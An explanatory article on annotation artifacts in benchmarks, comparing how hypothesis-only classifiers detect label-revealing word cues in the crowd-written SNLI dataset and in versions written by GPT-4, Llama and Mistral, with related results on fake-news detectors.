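# Stylistic artifacts in benchmarks written by a language model, and how models trained on human-written data score on them

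## What artifacts in a test set are and how they are detected

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. For a long time people wrote the items, often crowd workers paid to do small tasks through a website. Language models now write many of them, and a model that writes a test set is called its generator.

The people and models that write test items have habits of wording, and a habit that correlates with the correct answer is called an annotation artifact. For example, if false statements in a test tend to contain the word "not", a model can score points by looking for "not", without the skill that the test is supposed to measure. This makes a high score hard to interpret, because it may reflect the skill, the artifact or both. Much of what researchers know about annotation artifacts comes from a single task, natural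 language inference.

### Natural language inference and the Stanford dataset

In natural language inference (NLI) a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide how they relate. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment) or conflict with it (contradiction), or the premise may leave it open (neutral). Take the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) pairs it with three hypotheses:

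- "There are at least three people on a loading dock." One woman and two men make three, so the label is entailment.
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." Perhaps she is, but the premise gives no motive, so the label is neutral.
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." She is selling them, so the label is contradiction.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI because existing hand-labelled sets were too small to train neural networks on. The premises are photo captions from an earlier collection. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. The three labels are almost equally common because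 workers wrote one caption for each label.

Each worker is given a label and writes a sentence to fit it. The average worker did this more than 200 times, and each label has a shortcut. For a contradiction, the worker can add a negation or say that the people in the photo are sleeping, which conflicts with almost anything a caption describes. For an entailment, the worker can use vaguer words, replacing a dog with an animal, a beach with "outdoors", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a neutral sentence, the worker can add a purpose, a cause or an adjective that the caption does not settle. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found signs of all these shortcuts in the word statistics of SNLI. They also found that length partly predicts the label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation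 marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, probably because many workers just deleted words from the premise.

The workers' instructions may have strengthened these artifacts. Their one worked example gave the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and three sample answers: "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest markers of entailment in the corpus, and purpose clauses such as "to catch a stick" are typical of neutral items. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. A language model that generates a test set usually works from similar instructions and examples, so the same problem could affect its output.

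These artifacts don't make any single item wrong. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, and in 98% of those at least three of the five labels agreed. That kind of check looks at one pair at a time, but an artifact is a pattern across many pairs, such as "nobody" appearing under one label and hardly ever under the others. Someone reading the items one by one is unlikely to notice it.

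### The hypothesis-only classifier

The standard way to find artifacts is to withhold something that the task requires. In NLI that is the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the general procedure, which works for any task whose items have several parts:

1. Choose which part of each item to keep, here the hypothesis.
2. Strip every training and test item down to that part, leaving the labels as they are.
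3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the stripped training items.
4. Measure its accuracy on the stripped test items.

A hypothesis-only classifier is compared with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If the hypothesis carried no information about the label, so that P(label | hypothesis) = P(label) for every hypothesis, no hypothesis-only classifier could beat this baseline in the long run. On SNLI's test set the baseline is 34.3%. With 10,000 test items, chance variation is about half a percentage point, so a hypothesis-only classifier that scores even 37% is using something in the hypotheses that predicts the label.

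To see what it has found, researchers look for give-away words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, scored each word by the share of its occurrences that fall under a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

A word's score for a label is the share of examples containing the word that have that label. With three balanced labels, an uninformative word scores about 0.33 for each. In one count for SNLI, "sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction and "Nobody" scored 1.00. Frequency matters too, because a rare word with a high score has little effect on overall accuracy. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found the phrase "nobody is" 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always in examples labeled contradiction.

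The founding results date from 2018, when Gururangan and colleagues, Poliak and colleagues, and Masatoshi Tsuchiya ran the hypothesis-only test in parallel. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple off-the-shelf classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly without the premises. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a later corpus of 433,000 pairs drawn from ten genres of speech and writing. On its two test sets, the classifier reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against baselines of about 35%.

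Poliak and colleagues tested a neural classifier on ten datasets, and it beat the majority-class baseline on six. The gain was largest on SNLI, where the classifier reached 69.0% accuracy, and was about 20 points on MultiNLI. People wrote the hypotheses in these two datasets specifically for the task. The other eight were mostly made by automatically pairing or converting existing sentences, and the classifier gained nothing on four of them. This suggests that hypotheses written for the task contain more artifacts, but the pattern has exceptions. The classifier gained 21 points on one automatically converted dataset, and on another it seems to have exploited bad grammar, which was more common in items labelled "not entailed".

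A score above the baseline does not always come from writing habits. In the case with the 21-point gain, for instance, some hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient. A classifier can use ordinary knowledge to guess that this is true of "experts" and false of "the campaign". Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different category of bias, and arguably a legitimate part of understanding language, although it still lets a system answer without reading the premise.

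### What a partial-input test leaves open

The test's result depends on the classifier. On SNLI, published hypothesis-only accuracies include 61.6% (Román Jaimes, with a small neural network), 67.0%, 69.0% and 70.1% (Feng and colleagues, with the language model BERT). Each figure is a lower bound on how well labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone, since a better classifier might score higher.

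A low score is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination identified the label. A classifier that sees both sentences can label this dataset perfectly from the code words, but they are useless to a classifier that sees only one sentence. Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. They gave the hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. Given "camera", for example, the classifier correctly marked "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently by using an association between cameras and smiling in the training captions, which no human reader would call inference.

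Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. For these, the partial-input test hides the question and shows only the answer options. Models could often solve the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag this way by prompting alone, so other researchers extracted a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small language model trained on the options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

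A high score from a classifier that sees only part of each item does not show that models given the whole item rely on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. A leading NLI model of the time scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap could also arise because the hard items are more difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

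Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise when cues in the hypothesis are enough to predict the label. They picked SNLI items that a simple cue-based model had answered correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. One hypothesis reads "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise the girl is in a lush green field, and in the edited one she is in the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer both times. RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, gave the new correct label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change, but in only 42% when a neutral item became an entailment. Its accuracy on unedited items was 91%, so the cues may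 still have influenced its answers somewhat, but it clearly used the premises.

A larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), found more mixed results. It replaced premises with random ones from the same dataset, which should turn nearly every label to neutral. Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time, while models trained on RTE, a small NLI dataset with weaker hypothesis cues, did so at least 97% of the time. But strong cues did not always produce inattentive models. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, a classifier given only part of the input scored very high, yet models given the full input still responded to nearly every swap. Whether a model uses a cue therefore has to be measured separately from whether the cue exists. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which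 applies partial-input tests to models that judge why an AI agent failed, separates the two for the same reason.

Recent language models complicate the test further, because they can reason about the missing part. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of grade-school science questions. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes used shallow tricks, such as picking the odd one out, but they also tried to reconstruct the question. On the science set, when a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the items in training.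 Still, a model's success without the question is poor evidence that an item is badly written. The older method is easier to interpret because it uses a small classifier that has to learn its cues from the training items.

### Generated test sets and three separate questions

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) lists low cost, speed and constant availability as reasons to write benchmarks with a language model. It also cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers on one summarization task had probably used a language model, so hiring people no longer guarantees human-written data. Another reason is to avoid contamination. If a benchmark's items are in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers. According to *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026),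 the strongest benchmarks in that field rewrite every item for this reason, and builders also set the difficulty of items deliberately. Rewritten items can still be contaminated, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends checking for contamination whenever a language model generates test items.

People often treat three questions about a test set written by a language model as one: whether patterns in the items reveal their labels, whether those patterns are specific to the model that wrote them, and whether they change scores or rankings. The answers can differ, and the questions require different experiments.

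The right tool for detecting label leakage is a hypothesis-only classifier trained and tested on items from the same generator, which gives a same-source accuracy. Proebsting and Poliak had language models rewrite part of SNLI and found a lot of leakage. Chandak and colleagues saw signs of it in multiple-choice tests. Their options-only classifier scored 39% on MMLU, which is drawn largely from human examinations and where chance is 25%. It scored 61% on a replication of MMLU written entirely by a language model. On MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo had added wrong options to make ten per question, it scored 41%, with chance at 10%. These tests differ in more than authorship, so the figures do not isolate the generator's effect.

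Crowd workers and language models can leave some of the same cues to the correct label. For example, both may contradict a caption by saying that everyone is asleep. Researchers can check for shared cues by training a classifier on one source and testing it on another. Its score on the second source is called transfer accuracy, and only cues found in both sources contribute to it. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's items did much better on other models' items than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share some habits. A text may also carry a signature, a pattern that identifies its author without revealing the label. If a generator began every hypothesis with "In this scene" under all three labels, readers could recognise its work, but the phrase would not help a hypothesis-only classifier.

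Most users of a benchmark care about how artifacts affect scores and rankings, which partial-input tests cannot measure. If a leak helps every model equally, all scores rise and the order stays the same. A test set without any label cues might still overrate the model that wrote it, an effect known as self-bias. Measuring these effects requires running the evaluated models on more than one version of the test. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses language models to build tests of secure programming, did this by building 40 further scenarios with a different set of models. The two versions ranked the evaluated models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation above 0.9, where 1 means identical), and the paper found no systematic advantage for the models that had built the tests. A generator's habits of phrasing may matter more when the test items are sentences rather than programming tasks.

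## Rebuilding a human-written dataset with three language models

Proebsting and Poliak compared human and generated test sentences directly by having language models do part of the crowd workers' job on SNLI. The models received the same photo captions and instructions as the workers, so differences between the datasets should mostly come from the writers. Proebsting and Poliak released a first version of the study in 2024 and presented an extended one, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, at the COLING conference in January 2025.

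### Building and checking the datasets

The study began with four models from four companies: GPT-4, Llama-2 70b for Chat, Mistral 7b Instruct and PaLM 2 for Chat. Proebsting and Poliak also tried three models with public training data, which they could have searched for copies of SNLI, but left them out because they did not write accurate entailments.

Each prompt opens with the workers' instructions, including the sample answers for the caption about two dogs running through a field. It then asks for a true caption, a possibly true one and a false one for a single new premise. The answers must be in JSON, a machine-readable format, and the prompt repeats the sample answers in that format. The temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was 0.75, as a compromise between variety and reproducibility.

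To save money, the researchers used only a third of the premises in SNLI's training set, but all the premises in its evaluation set. This gave 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model. They compared these pairs with a matching part of SNLI. A check of word overlap indicated that the models had not copied SNLI's hypotheses.

The researchers then read 300 pairs from each source, three for each of 100 premises, and recorded how often they agreed with the label. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, a difference of five pairs, which is too small to mean anything. Agreement was 89.7% for Llama, 83.7% for Mistral and 77% for PaLM 2, which they dropped because it fell below 80%. Most disagreements were over entailments. They accepted only 70% of Mistral's entailments and 73% of Llama's, compared with 84% of GPT-4's and 87% of SNLI's.

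### Accuracy without the premise

For each of the four remaining datasets, Proebsting and Poliak trained two hypothesis-only classifiers, Naive Bayes and BERT. Naive Bayes is a simple method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and ignores word order. BERT takes the whole sentence into account. They didn't tune the classifiers because they only wanted to know whether artifacts were present. The table shows same-source accuracy next to the researchers' own agreement with the labels when they read both sentences.

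| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only | BERT, hypothesis only | Researchers, both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2 70b | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7b | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |

BERT got 72% of the human-written items right and 96% of GPT-4's, while guessing would get about 33%. With 6,525 evaluation items, chance could explain a gap of a point or two, but not 24 points.

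On the generated sets, BERT matched the labels about as often without the premise as the researchers did with it. This can happen because the label records what the language model was asked to write, and a classifier can often infer that request from the wording, even when the sentence doesn't fulfil it. Suppose Mistral is asked for a true caption and writes "There are people outdoors" about a photo taken in a kitchen. A careful reader would reject the entailment label, but a classifier that has learned to associate "There are" with entailment would still predict it.

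GPT-4 produced the most accurate labels of the three generators, but the artifacts in its hypotheses also revealed the most about those labels.

### Which words give the label away

To see what the classifiers had learned, the researchers scored each word by p(label | word), the probability of a label given that the word appears, as Poliak and colleagues had done. They then listed the words scoring at least 0.8 and ranked them by frequency.

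GPT-4's most frequent give-away word for contradiction is "swimming". It occurs 16,281 times in the training hypotheses and scores 0.92, so about 14,980 of those occurrences are in contradictions. Each label has 44,543 hypotheses, so about a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming. The top contradiction word in the matching part of SNLI is "sleeping", with 1,747 occurrences and a score of 0.84. It appears in only about 3% of the workers' contradictions.

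The pattern is similar for the other labels. These are the most frequent give-away words for each source, with the number of times they occur:

| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Humans (128) | tall (418) | sleeping (1,747) |
| GPT-4 | person (11,764) | to (7,087) | swimming (16,281) |
| Llama-2 70b | person (22,264) | Someone (4,092) | celebrity (2,359) |
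| Mistral 7b | There (16,707) | be (5,154) | The (38,491) |

For example, given the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the crowd worker wrote an entailment that still mentioned two women but placed them "outdoors", while the models mentioned only people, either outdoors or in nature. All four writers used vaguer words than the premise. For the contradiction, the worker put the women in a living room, Llama described a couple having a picnic, Mistral described the women shopping for clothes, and GPT-4 described them swimming in a pool.

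For entailments, people and models share a strategy and some of the words. "Activity" signals entailment in writing by the workers, GPT-4 and Llama, and "interacting" does so in writing by the workers and GPT-4. "Outdoors" is on all three models' lists of such words but not the workers'. The full SNLI corpus shows that people habitually use it for entailments too, and Román Jaimes lists the similar phrase "is outside" among that corpus's strong predictors of entailment.

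In neutral hypotheses, however, both people and models add details that the premise does not settle, but the ten most frequent give-away words for people do not overlap with those for any model. The workers favoured descriptions ("tall", "sad", "professional") and special occasions ("birthday", "vacation"). The models more often added intentions or relationships, with words such as "trying", "practicing" and "friends". The gap is narrower for two-word phrases, since Román Jaimes found "going to" and "practicing for" among the neutral cues in SNLI. Mistral also had a habit of its own, which was to write the uncertainty into the sentence instead of describing something that might be true. Its list includes "may" and "could", each with a score of 0.98.

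Each model reused certain scenes when writing contradictions. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of them, over a fifth of the total. Llama often wrote about celebrities signing autographs, and Mistral about people sitting on benches. The study reports more than 10,000 occurrences of "sitting on a bench" as well, although its table counts the word "bench" only 8,545 times. These scenes rule out most of the activities that captions describe, as sleeping does in contradictions written by people. In their earlier analysis of the human-written corpus, Poliak and colleagues found that three of the ten words that most strongly indicated contradiction referred to sleeping. The word "sleeping" also indicates contradiction in the GPT-4 and Llama data.

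Only Mistral has "not" and "no" among its ten most frequent give-away words, so negation is less widely shared than *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* suggests. The paper describes it as common to human and generated contradictions.

The 2025 version also looked for social stereotypes, which need not reveal the label at all. It scored pairs of words by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

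The score is high when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. In both human and generated hypotheses, words for women often occurred with words for clothing and leisure (yoga, tea, dresses), and words for men with words for suits and sports. Both people and models wrote some contradictions that simply changed the gender of the person in the premise. The models mentioned race much less often than the workers did.

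### How few words are enough

Proebsting and Poliak next asked how many give-away words a classifier needs. They ranked the words in each training set with a chi-squared test, which measures how strongly a word's presence is associated with a label. They trained Naive Bayes classifiers that used only the top-ranked words, from one up to fifty. With ten words, the classifier scored above 60% on every generated dataset but barely beat the majority-class baseline on SNLI.

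Going by the word counts, a rule that answers "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "swimming" and "entailment" otherwise would be right on about 44% of GPT-4's training items, compared with 33% for guessing. The same rule with "sleeping" would score about 34% on SNLI. A person who writes "Nobody is in a pool" gives the label away just as clearly as GPT-4 does, but the workers' cues are spread over many words that each occur rarely, so Naive Bayes needs a large vocabulary to reach 64% on SNLI.

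### Words copied from the prompt

Several give-away words appear in the prompt's example about the dogs. The entailed caption contains "outdoors", which is a give-away for entailment in all three models, and "There", which is one in GPT-4 and Mistral. The neutral caption contains "catch", a give-away for Llama, and "to", a give-away for GPT-4. Mistral seems to have copied most from the contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch". "The", "sitting" and "couch" are all on its list, and roughly 70% of its contradictions contain a capitalised "The". Proebsting and Poliak also count Llama's "Someone" as a copied word, but the printed prompt has only "Some puppies".

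They attribute these matches to the known tendency of language models to copy features from their context. That is plausible, but they did not test it by running the prompt with a different example. People may also copy from their context, though less. The crowd workers read the same sentence about the pets, and "couch" is one of their give-away words too. "There" is a give-away word only for the models, perhaps because the example appeared a second time just before they had to answer. The prompt cannot explain all the artifacts, since it mentions neither swimming pools nor celebrities.

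### What limits the comparison

Many people wrote SNLI, while a single model wrote each generated dataset. Even if every worker had a favourite contradiction, no single one could dominate the corpus. One worker's hypotheses might be as predictable as GPT-4's, but the study did not test this. Part of the gap between 72% and 96% may therefore come from comparing many writers with one, rather than from comparing people with machines.

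The workers also had advantages over the models. They could ask questions, and a list of frequently asked questions told them not to reuse the same sentence. A model that receives each premise in a separate prompt has no record of its earlier answers, so it cannot use them to avoid writing "swimming in a pool" thousands of times. This makes the comparison less fair, but it is just as relevant to benchmark builders who generate each item with a separate call to one model.

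*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* acknowledges two further limits. The study used one prompt, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's output. It also examined raw output, whereas most published datasets of this kind are filtered in some way. The models date from 2023 and are now far behind the best ones.

### Newer models, other tasks and other languages

Several more recent studies repeat parts of this design, but none repeats all of it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses for sentences that had appeared on Wikipedia since September 2026. For one set, the models followed MultiNLI's instructions for human writers, with pairs from that corpus as examples. Volunteers checked the labels, and 168 items remained. A simple hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5%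 on these items and 54.3% on MultiNLI itself. Negation words appeared in 39% of the contradictions.

Because the classifier learned from human-written text, the 65.5% reflects only cues that the new models share with people. A classifier trained on the new models' items could find more, but 168 items are too few to train one. The figure has a margin of error of several points, and the volunteers' check may have favoured clear-cut items. Still, it provides no evidence that the problem disappeared with better models. Telling the same two generators to avoid the best-known cues did help. On 148 items written that way, the classifier scored 41.9%, and none of the contradictions contained a negation word.

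Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested whether other language models could use the cues. They deleted every noun from both sets and measured how much above-chance accuracy eight models kept. The models kept 50% to 75% on the MultiNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the others. When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", all seven models they tested kept more on the other items than on the MultiNLI-style ones. With the sentences intact, every model scored at least 93% on both sets, so the cues could have raised scores only slightly.

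GPT-5.2 left similar traces in *SEA-NLI*, a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used the model to write NLI items for eight countries, in English and local languages. In a pilot study, they found that frequent words were associated with particular labels, and they banned those words from later prompts. They also discarded any item that either of two automatic classifiers could solve, and only 2.07% of items passed the first round. That figure is weak evidence of artifacts, because both classifiers saw the premise and could have solved items legitimately. The word-based filter ran only on the English versions, so the study does not show how strong such cues are in the local languages.

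Other prompts can produce different artifacts. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) describes an early attempt to generate NLI items with a separate prompt for each type of hypothesis. The neutral hypotheses were much shorter than the rest, and the contradictions nearly always contained negation. Length alone would have helped a classifier without access to the premise.

Outside NLI, the wording of the prompt has mattered less. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, used four kinds of prompt to generate datasets for several tasks with open models from the Qwen, Llama, Olmo and Gemma families. They trained a classifier on each dataset and tracked how often it labelled each item correctly during training. For sentiment and emotion, the choice of prompt had no consistent effect, and most generated datasets were easier to learn than the human-written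 ones. Give-away words or a lack of subtle or ambiguous examples could explain why they were easier, but the study does not separate the two. It does confirm that repetition is a problem, as the models produced so many near-duplicates that Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed. The generated data was harder to learn than the human data on one task, analysing the grammatical structure of sentences, probably because the models often produced faulty analyses.

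*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compared wrong answer options written by several language models with those written by people. The models' options resembled one another, most closely within the Qwen family, and mostly differed from the human ones.

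## Classifiers trained on human-written text, tested on generated text

A classifier usually does worse on data from a new source because some of the patterns it learned no longer hold. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) cites 2019 experiments in which BERT's accuracy on NLI fell significantly when the test items differed from its training items. Stronger models have the same problem. In *WANLI* (2022), Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI. It scored 90% on MultiNLI's development items, 68% on NLI items converted from a fact-checking dataset, and 32% on items that people had written to fool such models.

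Proebsting and Poliak found an exception that they called surprising. Their hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI scored much higher on GPT-4's version of the task than on SNLI itself.

### Accuracy for every pair of sources

They tested each classifier on all four evaluation sets, not only the one from its own source. These are the results for BERT, with one row per training set and one column per test set:

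| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

And these are the results for Naive Bayes:

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
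| SNLI | 64% | 67% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama | 49% | 85% | 70% | 77% |
| Mistral | 45% | 61% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 69% | 69% | 92% |

Classifiers trained on SNLI are more accurate on GPT-4's test items than on SNLI's own, by 16 points for BERT and 18 for Naive Bayes. Neither classifier gains nearly as much on the other two generators' items. BERT loses 2 points on Llama's items and 7 on Mistral's, while Naive Bayes gains 3 points on Llama's and scores the same on Mistral's.

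The result also holds with a small vocabulary. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* repeats the test with Naive Bayes classifiers that used only the 50 most informative words of their training set, and the one trained on SNLI again did better on GPT-4's items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a difference in the same direction in a small test with newer generators.

On each test set, the classifier trained on text from the same source still scored highest. BERT reached 96% on GPT-4's items when trained on GPT-4's writing and 88% when trained on SNLI, so GPT-4's items also contain some cues that a classifier cannot learn from the crowd workers' text.

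Proebsting and Poliak also suggest that the models may share biases, because classifiers trained on generated text scored much higher on other models' items than on SNLI. But SNLI is a hard test for every hypothesis-only classifier, including the one trained on it, which gets only 72% with BERT. Low scores in the SNLI column partly reflect this. A fairer comparison is the share of the available above-chance accuracy that a classifier keeps when it moves to a new source:

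share kept = (transfer accuracy − 1/3) / (same-source accuracy on that test set − 1/3)

For BERT, this gives:

| Trained on | Kept on SNLI | Kept on Llama | Kept on Mistral | Kept on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | – | 64% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama | 64% | – | 70% | 76% |
| Mistral | 46% | 76% | – | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 69% | 66% | – |

The Llama and Mistral rows fit the claim that models share biases, although Llama's gap between SNLI and Mistral is small. The GPT-4 row contradicts it, because by this measure what BERT learned from GPT-4 transferred better to the crowd workers' writing than to Llama's or Mistral's. Even the raw accuracies in that row are close, at 65% on SNLI, 73% on Llama and 68% on Mistral.

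The Naive Bayes results, unlike BERT's, support the original claim. Trained on GPT-4's text, Naive Bayes kept 58% of the available accuracy on SNLI, 69% on Llama's text and 76% on Mistral's. One possible reason is that Naive Bayes can only use the exact words it has seen, while BERT can treat related words alike. If BERT has learned to associate "individuals" with entailment, for example, it might respond the same way to "humans". If so, GPT-4 and the crowd workers are more alike in the kinds of words they choose than in the exact words.

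### How a new source can be easier than the old one

A simple model shows how transfer accuracy can exceed same-source accuracy. Suppose a classifier has learned a set of cues from SNLI. In some test set, a share c of the items contains one of these cues, and the cue points to the right label with probability p. On all other items the classifier guesses among three labels. Its accuracy is then:

accuracy = c × p + (1 − c) / 3

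With c = 0.60 and p = 0.85, accuracy is 0.64, which is what Naive Bayes scored on SNLI. With c = 0.90 and p = 0.87, accuracy is 0.82, which is what the same classifier scored on GPT-4's items. These values are only illustrative, because the study did not measure c or p, and other pairs would fit equally well. They show that a classifier can score higher on a new source without learning anything new, if the cues it already uses are more common or more reliable there.

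If known cues covered only 60% of GPT-4's items, the formula would limit accuracy to 0.73, even if every cue were always right. Greater reliability alone therefore cannot produce 0.82; coverage must also rise. For BERT to reach 0.88, at least 82% of GPT-4's items must contain a cue that BERT learned from human writing, a figure found by setting p to 1 and solving for c. This bound is rough because real cues vary in strength and can conflict within a sentence.

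The word counts offer some direct support. Three words are among the ten most frequent give-away words for the same label in both SNLI and GPT-4's data. The table shows how often each word occurs in the two equally large training sets and what share of those occurrences fall under that label.

| Word | Label | SNLI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 1,747 (84%) | 2,326 (91%) |
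| activity | entailment | 47 (83%) | 1,250 (97%) |
| interacting | entailment | 34 (85%) | 1,377 (98%) |

All three words are more frequent and more reliable in GPT-4's writing than in SNLI. The pattern is weaker in Llama's writing. Llama used "sleeping" 1,371 times, 82% of them in contradictions, so that cue is slightly weaker in its data than in SNLI. But the three words account for only a small part of the effect, since they occur about 5,000 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training hypotheses, far short of the coverage that the formula requires. Most of the transfer must come from words that were rarer or less reliable in SNLI, and from combinations of words.

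### The effect of wrong labels

Wrong labels could also explain why the classifiers trained on SNLI did worse on Mistral's and Llama's items than on GPT-4's. A classifier that answers a mislabelled item correctly may be marked wrong. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, but only 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's.

Wrong labels cannot explain the 16-point rise from SNLI to GPT-4's set, because agreement with the labels was 92.7% on SNLI and 94.3% on GPT-4's set, a difference far too small to produce that gain. They could explain part of the difference between the generators. Assume that BERT, trained on SNLI, gets every mislabelled item wrong. Since it scored 88% on GPT-4's set, it would have answered about 93% of the correctly labelled items correctly (0.88 / 0.943). At that rate it would score 84% on Llama's set and 78% on Mistral's, but it scored 70% and 65%.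 On this assumption, wrong labels account for about 4 of the 18 points between GPT-4 and Llama, and 10 of the 23 between GPT-4 and Mistral.

Even that conclusion may be too strong, because a classifier can agree with a wrong label. The agreement figures also come from small samples, so they have a margin of error of several points.

The study reports only overall accuracy, so it does not show how much of the remaining gap comes from Mistral's and Llama's unusual cues. Scoring the classifiers only on items whose labels the researchers had accepted would test this directly. Separate scores for each label would also help, since most of the rejected items were entailments.

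### Fake-news detectors

Studies of fake news report a similar pattern, but the results depend heavily on the composition of the training data. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, used two collections of human-written articles, GossipCop (celebrity news) and PolitiFact (political news). For each fake article, they gave ChatGPT the title and a short description and asked it to fabricate an article. They then trained ten detectors, using five language models in two sizes each. On GossipCop, the detectors identified 98% to 100% of the fake articles written by ChatGPT but 56% to 78% of those written by people.

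These detectors were trained on human-written text and on fake news written by ChatGPT, but not on any real news written by ChatGPT, so in that data anything typical of ChatGPT's style was a sign of a fake. Every generated article in the test was also fake, so a detector could score well by flagging style. To check for this, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles. The detectors recognised only 24% to 58% of the paraphrases as real. After the researchers added paraphrased real news to the training data, that rose to between 89% and 95%.

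A smaller experiment in the same study also points to surface features. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, caught 96% of ChatGPT's fakes and 47% of people's using measures such as punctuation, word length and emotional tone. When the researchers kept only the measures on which the two kinds of fakes did not differ significantly, accuracy fell to 87% on ChatGPT's fakes and rose to 54% on people's.

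The better test of transfer is in a second study, by Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*. They used the same articles and the same kinds of detectors but varied the training data, and in one condition the detectors trained only on human-written real and fake news. The test set contained all four kinds of article, with about 820 of each from GossipCop. These are the average accuracies of the ten detectors:

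| GossipCop articles | Written by people | Written by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| Real | 84.4% | 84.3% |

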